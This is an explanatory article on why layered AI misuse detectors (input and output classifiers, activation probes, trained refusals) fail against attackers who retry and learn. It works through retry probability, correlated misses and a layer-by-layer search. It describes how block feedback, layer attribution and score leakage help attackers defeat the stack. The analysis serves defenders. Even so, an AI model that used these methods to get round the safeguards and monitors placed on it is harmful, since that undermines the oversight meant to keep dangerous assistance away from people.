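# Why stacked detection layers fail against attackers who can retry and learn from being blocked

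## What a detection stack is and how an adaptive attacker differs from a fixed test

A detection stack is a series of two or more detectors around an AI model, in which a request, or the model's answer to it, must pass every detector. Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, build these stacks to stop people from getting dangerous help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Every detector makes mistakes, so developers hope that if one misses an attack, the next will catch it.

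Layered defence is much older than language models. Security engineers call it defence in depth, and safety researchers often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that something gets through only where the holes line up. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used that picture in *Constitutional Classifiers* to describe the safeguards they built at the AI company Anthropic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, described separate monitors on inputs and outputs as standard for the most capable models.

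### One request on its way through

A detection stack might have four layers: an input classifier, the model's trained refusals, a probe on the model's activations, and an output classifier. A user might ask how to purify a restricted chemical and word the request to look innocent.

The input classifier comes first. It is usually a second language model trained only to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. If the estimate is too high, the user gets a refusal and the main model never processes the request. Otherwise, the request goes through.

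The main model may still refuse the request. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, for example by having people rate its answers and adjusting it towards the answers they prefer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* calls this training the first line of defence, but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The training counts as a layer because a request has to get past it, even though no separate detector makes the decision. Suppose the innocent wording works and the model begins to write.

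For each token (a word or piece of a word), the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. This takes almost no extra computation because the activations already exist. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Probes also examine activations rather than text, and according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes minimum safeguards for AI services, such monitors are in many cases harder to bypass than text filters.

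The output classifier comes last and examines the answer itself. The version that Sharma and colleagues built produces a new score at every token and cuts the answer off as soon as the score is too high, but the user keeps any text already received. In one of their tests, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer, and for a while it looked as if a participant had beaten the classifiers.

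*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) formalizes a detection stack as a model $m$ with an input classifier $f_q$ and an output classifier $f_r$. Given a query $q$, the system returns the answer $m(q)$ only if both classifier scores are below their limits $t_q$ and $t_r$, so that $f_q(q) < t_q$ and $f_r(m(q)) < t_r$. Otherwise it returns a refusal or nothing.

In some systems with several detectors, an attacker does not have to evade all of them. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe screens all traffic with a probe and passes only about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, whose score it then combines with the probe's. This saves a great deal of computation, but an exchange that the probe lets through never reaches the larger classifier. A miss by the probe is therefore a miss by the whole system, and the arithmetic for stacked detectors does not apply.

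### Thresholds and false alarms

A detector scores each request, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system starts blocking. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate, which is the probability that a harmful attempt passes. It also causes more false alarms, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. For example, a toxicology student and a poisoner may ask nearly the same question.

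Strict thresholds can cause many false alarms. Sharma and colleagues tuned their first prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. On a service with a million requests a day, the prototype would refuse 440,000 requests, while the later version would add 3,800 refusals. Thresholds do not explain the whole difference, since the later version had better training data and covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider scope, which included biological and nuclear weapons, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%.

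Developers tend to fix the false-alarm rate first and accept whatever miss rate follows. Sharma and colleagues searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks while staying under set limits on how often harmless conversations were flagged. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a month's trial. Badly scaled scores are a problem when the limit is that tight. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a detector can rank attacks above harmless texts on average and still leave many attacks below the threshold.

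A threshold that suits one group of users may not suit another. *AgentShield* (2026) tested two off-the-shelf detectors in several languages. One flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish inputs and 75% of harmless Arabic ones, while the other missed almost every attack in every language.

A stack refuses a request if any layer blocks it, so false alarms accumulate. If four layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, independently of one another, the stack blocks $1 - 0.99^4$, or about 3.9%. Real stacks can do much worse. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small open model and set every adjustable threshold to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. They then tried 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. The model refused 8% of these with no safeguards, between 8% and 39% with one, and 83% with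 all seven. Of the 83 refused prompts, 23 had not been refused with any single safeguard. Two of the seven safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and combining those two produced additional refusals. These prompts are a hard test and the model is old, so the 83% doesn't predict the rate for a commercial service, but it suggests that measuring layers one at a time can greatly understate a stack's false-alarm rate.

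### The case for layers: 1 in 10,000

The argument in favour is nevertheless a strong one. Suppose each of the four layers misses 10% of attacks. No developer would trust a dangerous model to any one of them. But if the misses are independent, meaning that an attack which has passed one layer is no more likely than any other to pass the next, the probabilities multiply:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

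If four layers fail independently and each misses 1 attack in 10, the stack misses 1 in 10,000. A fifth layer of the same quality would reduce that to 1 in 100,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the general rule that, when failures are independent, the stack's miss rate is the product of its layers' miss rates. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, uses the special case $p^n$, for $n$ layers that each fail with probability $p$.

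Stacking is attractive because it reduces misses much faster than it adds false alarms. With 1% false alarms per layer, going from one layer to four roughly quadruples the false alarms and divides the misses by a thousand. Lowering a single detector's threshold to get the same reduction in misses would usually mean refusing far more customers. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) argues that an attack has to get past every layer to succeed, so on this view the attacker also has the harder task. Lohn warns that each extra defence may slow processes, annoy users or add expense, which limits how many are practical.

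On recorded attacks, added layers provide much of the expected protection. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts from a large test programme and ran them against different versions of their system. The model with only its trained refusals gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The trained refusals contributed little, since a model without any safety training reached only about 16%, a low rate that the team attributed to participants changing the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

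Developers can also try to make the layers independent by combining different kinds of detectors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less with each other than the scores of two text classifiers did. Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the stack's exact miss rate only if the correlation between their misses is zero. Working out how far real stacks fall short of independence takes both probability theory and measurement.

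### What counts as a successful attack

Two kinds of attack matter for these stacks, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model designer's intentions, typically to obtain harmful content. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by planting instructions in a web page or email that the model will process, so that the model leaks the user's data or sends messages the user never wanted.

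McKenzie and colleagues let attackers disguise a request as much as they like, but the judge compares the answer with the original request. An attack that gets past every detector still fails if the answer is irrelevant to that request.

A universal jailbreak is one method that works for most harmful requests in a domain, while an ordinary jailbreak may work for only a single question. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need detailed answers to a long series of questions, and those answers would have to be reliable enough to use without being able to check them. Their test programme used ten questions, and the team looked for a method that could get answers to all ten with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. A defence can pass such a test while leaking answers to single questions, and theirs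 did leak some.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, but papers calculate it in different ways. The 0.5% above counts single prompts. McKenzie and colleagues count a harmful request as a success for the attacker if any one of 40 to 1,000 tries works, depending on the attack method, so their rates can't be compared with the 0.5%. A clearer measure is the attack success rate at N, the share of attack goals that the attacker reaches at least once within N attempts, where an attempt is one submission that ends in a block or a pass. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* observes that a single rate still doesn't show which layer stopped the attacks, which a defender would want to know.

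### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a fixed attack set against it. This is a list of attacks that is collected before the test and doesn't change in response to the defence. Such tests are repeatable and allow fair comparison between products. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers have come to rely on them, often reusing prompts that became known because they worked against earlier models.

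An adaptive attacker changes the next attempt based on the defence's design or its responses to earlier attempts. The attacker may be a person or a program that generates variations and keeps the promising ones. Automation alone does not make an attack adaptive. Nasr and colleagues object to tests that run a standard attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

The same prompt can belong to either kind of test. The people in Anthropic's programme were adaptive attackers while they were probing the prototype. When the researchers replayed those prompts against the improved classifiers, the prompts became a fixed attack set. Sharma and colleagues caution that the improved system's low rates may not be representative, because nobody had tried to beat it.

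A miss rate therefore depends on both the detector and the particular population of attacks it faces. Alotaibi and Ahmed go further and treat a safeguard's strength as a property of the stack, the attacker and the guarded model together. In the four-layer example, a layer that misses 10% of a fixed set of attacks may miss far more of what an adaptive attacker sends.

### What an attacker can learn from an attempt

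An attacker needs feedback to adapt. Feedback ranges from a bare refusal to complete knowledge of the system, and the list below goes roughly from least to most informative.

1. Block or pass. The attacker learns whether the system as a whole refused, and nothing about why.
2. Layer attribution. The attacker also learns which layer blocked the attempt. A fixed refusal message can give this away, and so can the time the system takes to respond. McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2025 that the programming interface of Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's leading model, disclosed which component had blocked a query, and that an attacker could infer the same for OpenAI's GPT-5 over successive queries.
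3. Confidence score. The attacker sees a number and can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Where the target hides its scores, a similar detector that is open to the public may serve as a substitute.
4. Full knowledge of the design. The attacker has the detectors' internal parameters and can calculate how a change to the input would move the score.

An attacker can have the last item, unlike the others, before making any attempt. Security researchers commonly assume the attacker has it. This assumption goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Nasr and colleagues apply the assumption to defences for language models.

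Real tests often mix the levels. Sharma and colleagues described their system's architecture to participants but did not give them its parameters. After a first submission, they also told participants which answers were detailed enough, feedback that a real attacker without expertise would not have.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is the chance for one attempt, and an attacker may make thousands. It also assumes that the layers miss independently and that the attacker learns nothing from being blocked, so the thousandth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. Lohn drops this last assumption partway through the paper, which requires a different formula from there on.

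## Probability: how misses combine over attempts and across layers

A stack that misses 1 attempt in 10,000 still loses to an attacker who makes enough attempts, because the attacker needs only one pass. Write $q$ for the stack's miss rate and suppose, for now, that every attempt has the same chance of passing, whatever happened before it. The stack blocks one attempt with probability $1-q$ and all $N$ attempts with probability $(1-q)^N$. The chance of at least one pass is therefore

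$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With a miss rate of $q = 0.0001$, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 9.5% chance of getting through. The chance rises to about 50% after 6,900 attempts and 95% after 30,000. For any small miss rate, it reaches 50% after roughly $0.7/q$ attempts. A person making one attempt a minute would need 115 hours to make 6,900 attempts, while a program making one a second would need less than two hours.

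A detector that computes its score from the text alone gives the same text the same score every time, so an attacker has to change a blocked prompt to get it through. Lohn similarly observes that when computer worms and botnets repeat a single attack, the copies typically all fail or all succeed. Resending an unchanged prompt can work against the guarded model itself, because developers usually let a model choose its words partly at random. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that earlier researchers had obtained jailbreaks by sampling many answers to one unchanged prompt.

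### What a clean test shows

Developers don't know $q$. They can run $n$ attack attempts, and if the stack blocks every one they would like to conclude that $q$ is tiny. How tiny depends on $n$. A stack with miss rate $q$ produces a clean run of $n$ attempts with probability $(1-q)^n$, and a test at 95% confidence rules out only those values of $q$ that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. Solving $(1-q)^n = 0.05$ gives

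$$q \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Blocking 1,000 attempts in a row shows only that the miss rate is probably below 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. To support a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs to block about 30,000 in a row.

Engineers who build safety-critical software have used this arithmetic for decades. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that it takes about 4,600 failure-free trials to show with 99% confidence that a failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, and about 46,000 for 1 in 10,000. They also report that the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor went through a test of this kind.

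If the true miss rate equals the bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. That is the pessimistic case, but someone who started out treating every miss rate as equally likely would still, after seeing $n$ blocked attempts, put the chance of at least one pass in the next $n$ at about one half. A developer who wants to promise better odds than that needs evidence besides the clean test.

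The first of two conditions that Littlewood and colleagues set is that test inputs must be statistically similar to the inputs in real use, since a reliability figure from one environment does not carry over to another. Attackers choose the inputs to a detection stack, so a test with no misses on a fixed attack set bounds the miss rate only for attacks like those in the set.

The other condition concerns repairs. A change that removes one fault may introduce another, so the conservative approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the trials since the last repair. Under this rule, a developer who retrains a classifier after every reported jailbreak would restart the count each time, and few developers could maintain a count of 30,000 for long.

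### When some goals are harder than others

The formula above uses one miss rate for every attack goal, but the rate varies by goal. A model may produce a mildly rude joke on the third attempt and still refuse to explain nerve agents on the three-thousandth.

Suppose an attacker has 100 goals, and each attempt succeeds 20% of the time on half of them and never on the other half. The average success rate is 10%. At that rate, the formula predicts that the attacker will reach more than 99.99% of the goals within 100 attempts each, but the attacker will reach only 50. Whenever goals differ in difficulty, using a single average rate overstates how many the attacker will reach.

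Feng and colleagues handle this by giving each goal its own success probability $\theta$ and assuming that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$$

and its average is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the density rises steeply towards zero, which means that many goals are nearly impossible on any one attempt.

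A goal with success probability $\theta$ survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of goals that remain unbroken:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here ASR@N is the attack success rate after $N$ attempts, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. When goals vary, the unbroken share shrinks as $N^{-\alpha}$, much more slowly than the exponential decline that a single common rate would produce.

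The power of $N$ comes from the hardest goals, because after $N$ attempts the goals the attacker has not reached are mostly those with $\theta$ below about $1/N$. Near zero, the share of a Beta distribution that lies below $1/N$ is proportional to $(1/N)^\alpha$. So $\alpha$ measures how crowded the distribution is near zero, which is the only part that matters once $N$ is large.

Feng and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$ in a simulation. With these values, the average success rate on one attempt is $0.4/4.4$, or about 9%. The law predicts that the attacker will have reached 73% of the goals after 100 attempts at each and 89% after 1,000. Every tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of goals not yet reached to about 40% of what it was. If every goal had the same 9% success rate, the expected share reached would be 99.99% after only 100 attempts at each. The law's approximation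 is close at 100 attempts, where the exact formula gives 73.6%, but poor for small numbers of attempts. At 10 attempts, it gives 33%, while the exact answer is 41%.

The right calculation for a defender depends on what the attacker wants. The Beta law describes an attacker who keeps trying for one particular goal. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer, and picks a new goal at random each time, faces the average success rate on every attempt. Feng and colleagues also derive this case, where the simple compounding formula applies again. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, this attacker is almost certain to get at least one harmful answer within 100 attempts.

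### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To fit the model, a tester makes $n$ attempts at each of $K$ goals and counts the successes $k_i$ on each goal. The best values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are those that make the observed counts most probable, which means maximizing

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{B(\alpha+k_i,\;\beta+n-k_i)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, the constant that makes the distribution's total probability 1. The tester then takes the measured success rate at $n$ and extends it:

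$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If the attacker has reached 70% of the goals after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the share of goals not yet reached falls from 30% to about 12% by 1,000 attempts.

The simpler method of estimating each goal's success rate from its own attempts, then compounding it, predicts too few successes. This is the opposite error from using a common average rate, and it comes from goals that show no successes. A goal with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing none in 100 attempts. Its estimated rate is then zero, which implies it is safe however many attempts follow, but the attacker has a 99% chance of reaching it within 1,000 attempts.

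Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They tested twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges of whether an answer was harmful. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to measure the actual success rate, then used 100 of those attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000. Across the twelve published results, the new method's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The paper's abstract also gives 1.66 for the new method, but its introduction gives 1.25.

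That is impressive for a tenfold extrapolation. The largest error was about 6 points (82.5% predicted, 88.6% actual). Feng and colleagues say the remaining errors tend to be underestimates, which are worse for a defender than overestimates. They also find that spreading a limited number of attempts over many goals works better than concentrating them on a few. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most stable with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

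The fitted values explain a result that casts doubt on ranking defences by a single attempt. In the table, the middle columns give the fitted parameters, the first success-rate column gives the average they imply, and the last column gives the rate that Feng and colleagues measured. All three rows use the same judge.

| Attack and target | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Success at 1 attempt | Success at 1,000 |
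|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by a specially trained model on GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 75% |
| Random-variation attack on GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 93% |
| Random-variation attack on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5% | 98% |

Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained attack is clearly better on the first attempt, but the cruder one overtakes it at 15 attempts. The trained attack succeeds right away on some requests and hardly ever on others, so retrying adds little. The crude attack has a modest chance of success on almost every request, so retrying helps it more.

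The last two rows use the same attack on different targets. Llama looks about three times as robust as GPT-4.1-mini on one attempt but is weaker at 1,000. With the other judge, Llama again looks far stronger at first, but both models end at about 88%. A developer who compares two stacks on single attempts could likewise pick the one that is weaker against repeated attempts.

One sentence in the paper has the role of $\alpha$ backwards, stating that risk grows rapidly when $\alpha$ is small. In both the formula and the fitted values above, the unbroken share falls faster when $\alpha$ is larger.

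The model assumes that every goal eventually falls, because a Beta distribution gives no goal a per-attempt success probability of exactly zero. The curve therefore doesn't prove that every goal will fall. Feng and colleagues offer a variant in which a fraction $\pi$ of goals is unbreakable and the success rate levels off at $1-\pi$. Whether a real stack has such goals is an empirical question. The Beta distribution fitted acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations. For the other three, they cite borderline results or too many goals with probabilities near 0 or 1.

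Judges' mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful. Over 1,000 attempts at a goal that no attack can reach, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one success. Such errors may explain part of the gap between the study's two judges, which recorded success rates of 98% and 88% for the random-variation attack on Llama at 1,000 attempts.

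The targets were also models protected only by their own training, and the attacks didn't use earlier responses. The study is a good test of the statistics of repetition, but it didn't test a detection stack. Showing how far the pattern extends requires measured curves from other systems.

### How much each extra layer buys

Repetition favours the attacker, and the defender can answer by adding layers. Lohn puts both into one formula. If each of $n$ layers misses an attempt with probability $p$, the layers miss independently, and the attacker makes $N$ independent attempts, then the chance of at least one pass is

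$$L = 1-(1-p^n)^N$$

This is the compounding formula with $q = p^n$. When $L$ is small, it simplifies to $N \approx L/p^n$, where $N$ is the number of attempts that gives the attacker a chance $L$ of getting through. Each added layer multiplies $N$ by $1/p$, or by ten if each layer misses 10% of attempts. At that miss rate, an attacker facing four layers has even odds of getting through after about 6,900 attempts, while eight layers raise that number to about 69 million.

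The individual layers don't have to be good. In one of Lohn's examples, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time leave a 0.1% chance that any of five attackers succeeds. Keeping the chance that low against five thousand attackers would take about eight more defences of the same quality. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can compensate for exponential increases in the number of independent attacks.

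Lohn also assumes that all layers have the same miss rate. This is cautious because, for a given average miss rate, unequal layers let less through. Two layers that each miss 10% let through 1% together, while layers that miss 2% and 18% let through 0.36%.

This is the best argument for stacking, and a strong one, but Lohn models cyber defence in general, with firewalls and passwords among the examples, and assumes without testing that the layers fail independently. The formula also leaves out attackers who learn. If it described real detectors, even attackers with automation could not keep up, because each layer the defender added would multiply the effort they needed.

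### When layers miss the same attacks

Suppose 10% of attacks are hard to detect and 90% are easy. Each layer misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones, so its overall miss rate is $0.1 \times 0.55 + 0.9 \times 0.05$, which is 10%. Assume also that, once the type of attack is known, a miss by one layer doesn't change the probability that the next layer misses.

Two layers let through $0.1 \times 0.55^2 + 0.9 \times 0.05^2$, or 3.25% of attacks, compared with 1% if their miss rates multiplied. The ratio between these two figures grows quickly as layers are added. The table gives the stack's miss rate and the number of attempts that gives an attacker a 50% chance of getting through, assuming each attempt is a new attack from the same mixture.

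| Layers | Miss rate if independent | Even odds after | Miss rate with two types | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7 | 10% | 7 |
| 2 | 1% | 69 | 3.25% | 21 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 690 | 1.68% | 41 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 6,900 | 0.92% | 75 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 69,000 | 0.50% | 137 |

The chance of an attack getting past all four layers has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 109, even though no single layer has changed. A developer who tested the layers one at a time would find a 10% miss rate for each and would not detect the problem.

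An attack that gets past a layer is more likely to be a hard one. Before the first layer, the chance that it is hard is 10%. After one pass the chance is 55%, and after three it is 99%, so the fourth layer faces almost only attacks that it misses more than half the time. Each further layer roughly halves what remains, whereas independent layers would each cut it to a tenth. To offset a thousand times more attempts, the defender would need about twelve more layers instead of three, and all twelve would add false alarms.

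For two layers there is an exact expression. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a layer misses attack $x$, the same for both layers. The chance that both miss a random attack is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the product that the independence assumption gives, and the second is the variance of difficulty across attacks. In the example, the variance is 0.0225, more than twice the product.

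Variation in difficulty also slowed the attacker in the Beta model. In both cases, it makes later outcomes resemble earlier ones. A goal that has survived 100 attempts is probably hard and will survive more, which helps the defender. Across layers the same effect hurts the defender, because an attack that has passed three layers is probably hard to detect and will pass a fourth.

In the two-type example, adding layers still drives the miss rate towards zero, but more slowly. If some attacks are certain to pass every layer, the miss rate can't fall below the share of attacks that do so. Suppose 1 attack in 1,000 uses a disguise that no detector in the stack can interpret. The stack then misses at least 0.1% of attacks, however many layers it has, and an attacker drawing from that mixture has at least an even chance of getting through within about 700 attempts.

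### The lesson from redundant software

Software engineers went through this argument in the 1980s over N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote on the results. If the teams' mistakes were independent, a few mediocre programs would make an excellent system. The aerospace and railway industries were already using forms of it.

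Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave the first serious mathematical account of why redundant software might be less reliable than hoped. They imagined a large population of programmers and defined $\theta(x)$ as the proportion whose programs would fail on input $x$. Two programs chosen at random from this population fail independently on any particular input. On a random input, they fail independently if and only if $\theta$ is the same for every input that can occur, and hardly any real task could satisfy this condition.

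Even teams that never communicate or copy each other will tend to fail together as long as some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case of four possible programs and five possible inputs. A program chosen at random fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying that rate by itself gives a joint failure rate of 0.00336% for two programs, but the correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher, so adding the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

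Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million test cases and compared the outputs with those of a program they trusted.

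Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Their examination of the faults is at least as useful as the statistics. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from both universities shared faults, so common teaching doesn't explain them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which holds in mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

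Advocates of N-version programming criticized the study. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately. In the original paper, they had limited the finding to one small program and said the result did not mean that N-version programming doesn't work.

Littlewood and colleagues report that Knight and Leveson also looked at every possible group of three versions with a majority vote. These groups were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, though some were considerably less reliable than some single versions. In a separate experiment with a main program and a backup, the backup masked about 70% of the failures. These results suggest that redundancy helps, but less than we would expect from multiplying the failure probabilities, and how much it helps has to be measured for each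 system.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires. This follows from the bound from clean tests, because checking independence precisely enough to claim a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 takes as many attempts as testing the whole stack, which is 30,000. Multiplying appeals to developers because it seems to avoid those attempts. They can test four layers a few hundred times each and multiply the miss rates to get 1 in 10,000, but that figure is justified only if the layers miss independently.

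### Choosing layers that fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to programs from one population, written under the same conditions. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to forced diversity, in which a project deliberately makes teams work differently, for example in different programming languages. Each method then has its own difficulty function. For layers $A$ and $B$, the chance that both miss a random attack becomes

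$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the attacks that are hard for one layer tend to be easy for the other, and the stack then misses fewer attacks than independent layers would. Suppose half of all attacks use an unusual language and half use an innocent cover story. One detector misses 19% of the unusual-language attacks and 1% of the cover-story attacks, and a second detector does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% that independent layers would miss. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reaches the same conclusion for redundant systems in general and calls the improvement theoretically possible.

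Probability theory therefore doesn't require stacked layers to miss the same attacks, but it is unclear whether developers can find layers that differ in the right way. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures. The equivalent for AI detectors might be training the same classifier twice with different settings and counting it as two layers.

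AI detectors share several traits that could make them miss the same inputs. Many are language models, and a developer may train two of them from the same base model. If that base model handles a rare language badly, both detectors will too. A probe is even more closely tied to the model it protects, because it takes that model's activations as input. When a cover story leads the model to process a harmful request as innocent, the activations may reflect that interpretation, and the model's trained refusals and the probe could then fail for the same reason.

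Training data is another likely source of shared misses. Developers collect known attacks and use them to train and test every layer, so all the layers become good at catching the same attacks. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing software may similarly remove the unusual faults of individual programs and leave the common ones. Patching every layer against whatever a red team finds could have the same effect on a stack, leaving it open to attacks that were in no layer's tests.

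Some of the difficulty is inherent in the task. A toxicology student and a poisoner may send the same sentence, and detectors that examine only that sentence can't tell them apart, however varied the detectors are. An output classifier has an advantage because it examines the answer, which may be recognizable even when the question is disguised. Pairing an input classifier with an output classifier is therefore more promising than pairing two input classifiers, even if one company trains the input and output classifiers on the same base model.

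Direct evidence on AI detectors is weaker than these arguments. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier agree less than two text classifiers do. This is encouraging but indirect, because the stack's miss rate depends on how often both scores fall below their thresholds on harmful attempts. Two detectors can disagree about most traffic and still miss the same few harmful attempts.

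The replayed attacks from Anthropic's test programme come closer to showing whether layers miss independently. Adding the output classifier reduced harmful answers from 2% to 0.5%, so about a quarter of the prompts that had beaten the earlier layers beat that one too. Testing independence would also require the output classifier's miss rate on all the harmful prompts. If that rate were also about a quarter, the layers were independent on this set, but if it were only 5%, they shared far more misses than independent layers would.

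A developer can test whether two layers miss attacks independently by having both check the same 1,000 attacks, even those the other blocks, and counting the misses. If each layer misses 100 and the misses are independent, about 10 attacks should get past both. If 40 do, the pair misses four times as many attacks as the product of the two miss rates predicts. Counting the shared misses takes no extra testing and is more informative than the two separate miss rates. But when the layers are good, there are too few shared misses to estimate their rate reliably.

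The combined miss rate also holds only for the mix of attacks in the test. Suppose the attacker sends only the hard attacks against the same four-layer stack. The layers miss attacks of that type independently, so a developer who measured the correlation between layers on this attacker's traffic would find none. Multiplying their miss rates would then give the correct combined rate, $0.55^4$, or about 9%. The attacker would have better than even odds of getting through at least once by the eighth attempt.

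## Search theory: what an attacker learns from a blocked attempt

An attacker who wants to send only hard-to-detect attacks must first find out which ones those are, and blocked attempts can help. An attacker who learns from blocked attempts is conducting a search, so the attempts are no longer independent with a fixed chance of success, as the compounding formula assumes. The number of attempts needed depends on how much each result narrows the search.

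### An attacker who keeps what works

Lohn models a simple version of this search, in which the attacker faces $n$ layers and each layer misses an attempt with probability $p$. Once one attempt gets past a layer, all later attempts do too. If nine attempts fail at the first layer and the tenth gets past it, the attacker reuses whatever made the tenth work, and every later attempt reaches the second layer.

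When each try succeeds with probability $p$, the average number of failures before the first success is $(1-p)/p$. The attacker goes through this once per layer, so the expected number of blocked attempts is

$$N = \frac{n(1-p)}{p}$$

Suppose each of four layers misses 10% of attempts. An attacker who learns from being blocked can beat the layers one at a time, and is blocked an average of nine times per layer, or 36 times in total. Without learning, the attacker has to get past all four layers in the same attempt, and is blocked an average of 9,999 times before succeeding if the layers miss independently.

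| Layers | Expected blocked attempts without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 99 | 18 |
| 3 | 999 | 27 |
| 4 | 9,999 | 36 |
| 5 | 99,999 | 45 |

With four layers, an attacker who learns from being blocked has a 50% chance of getting through by the 34th attempt and a 95% chance by the 73rd. An attacker who doesn't learn needs about 6,900 and 30,000 attempts to reach the same chances. A fifth layer adds nine attempts for the attacker who learns and multiplies the number of attempts by ten for the one who doesn't.

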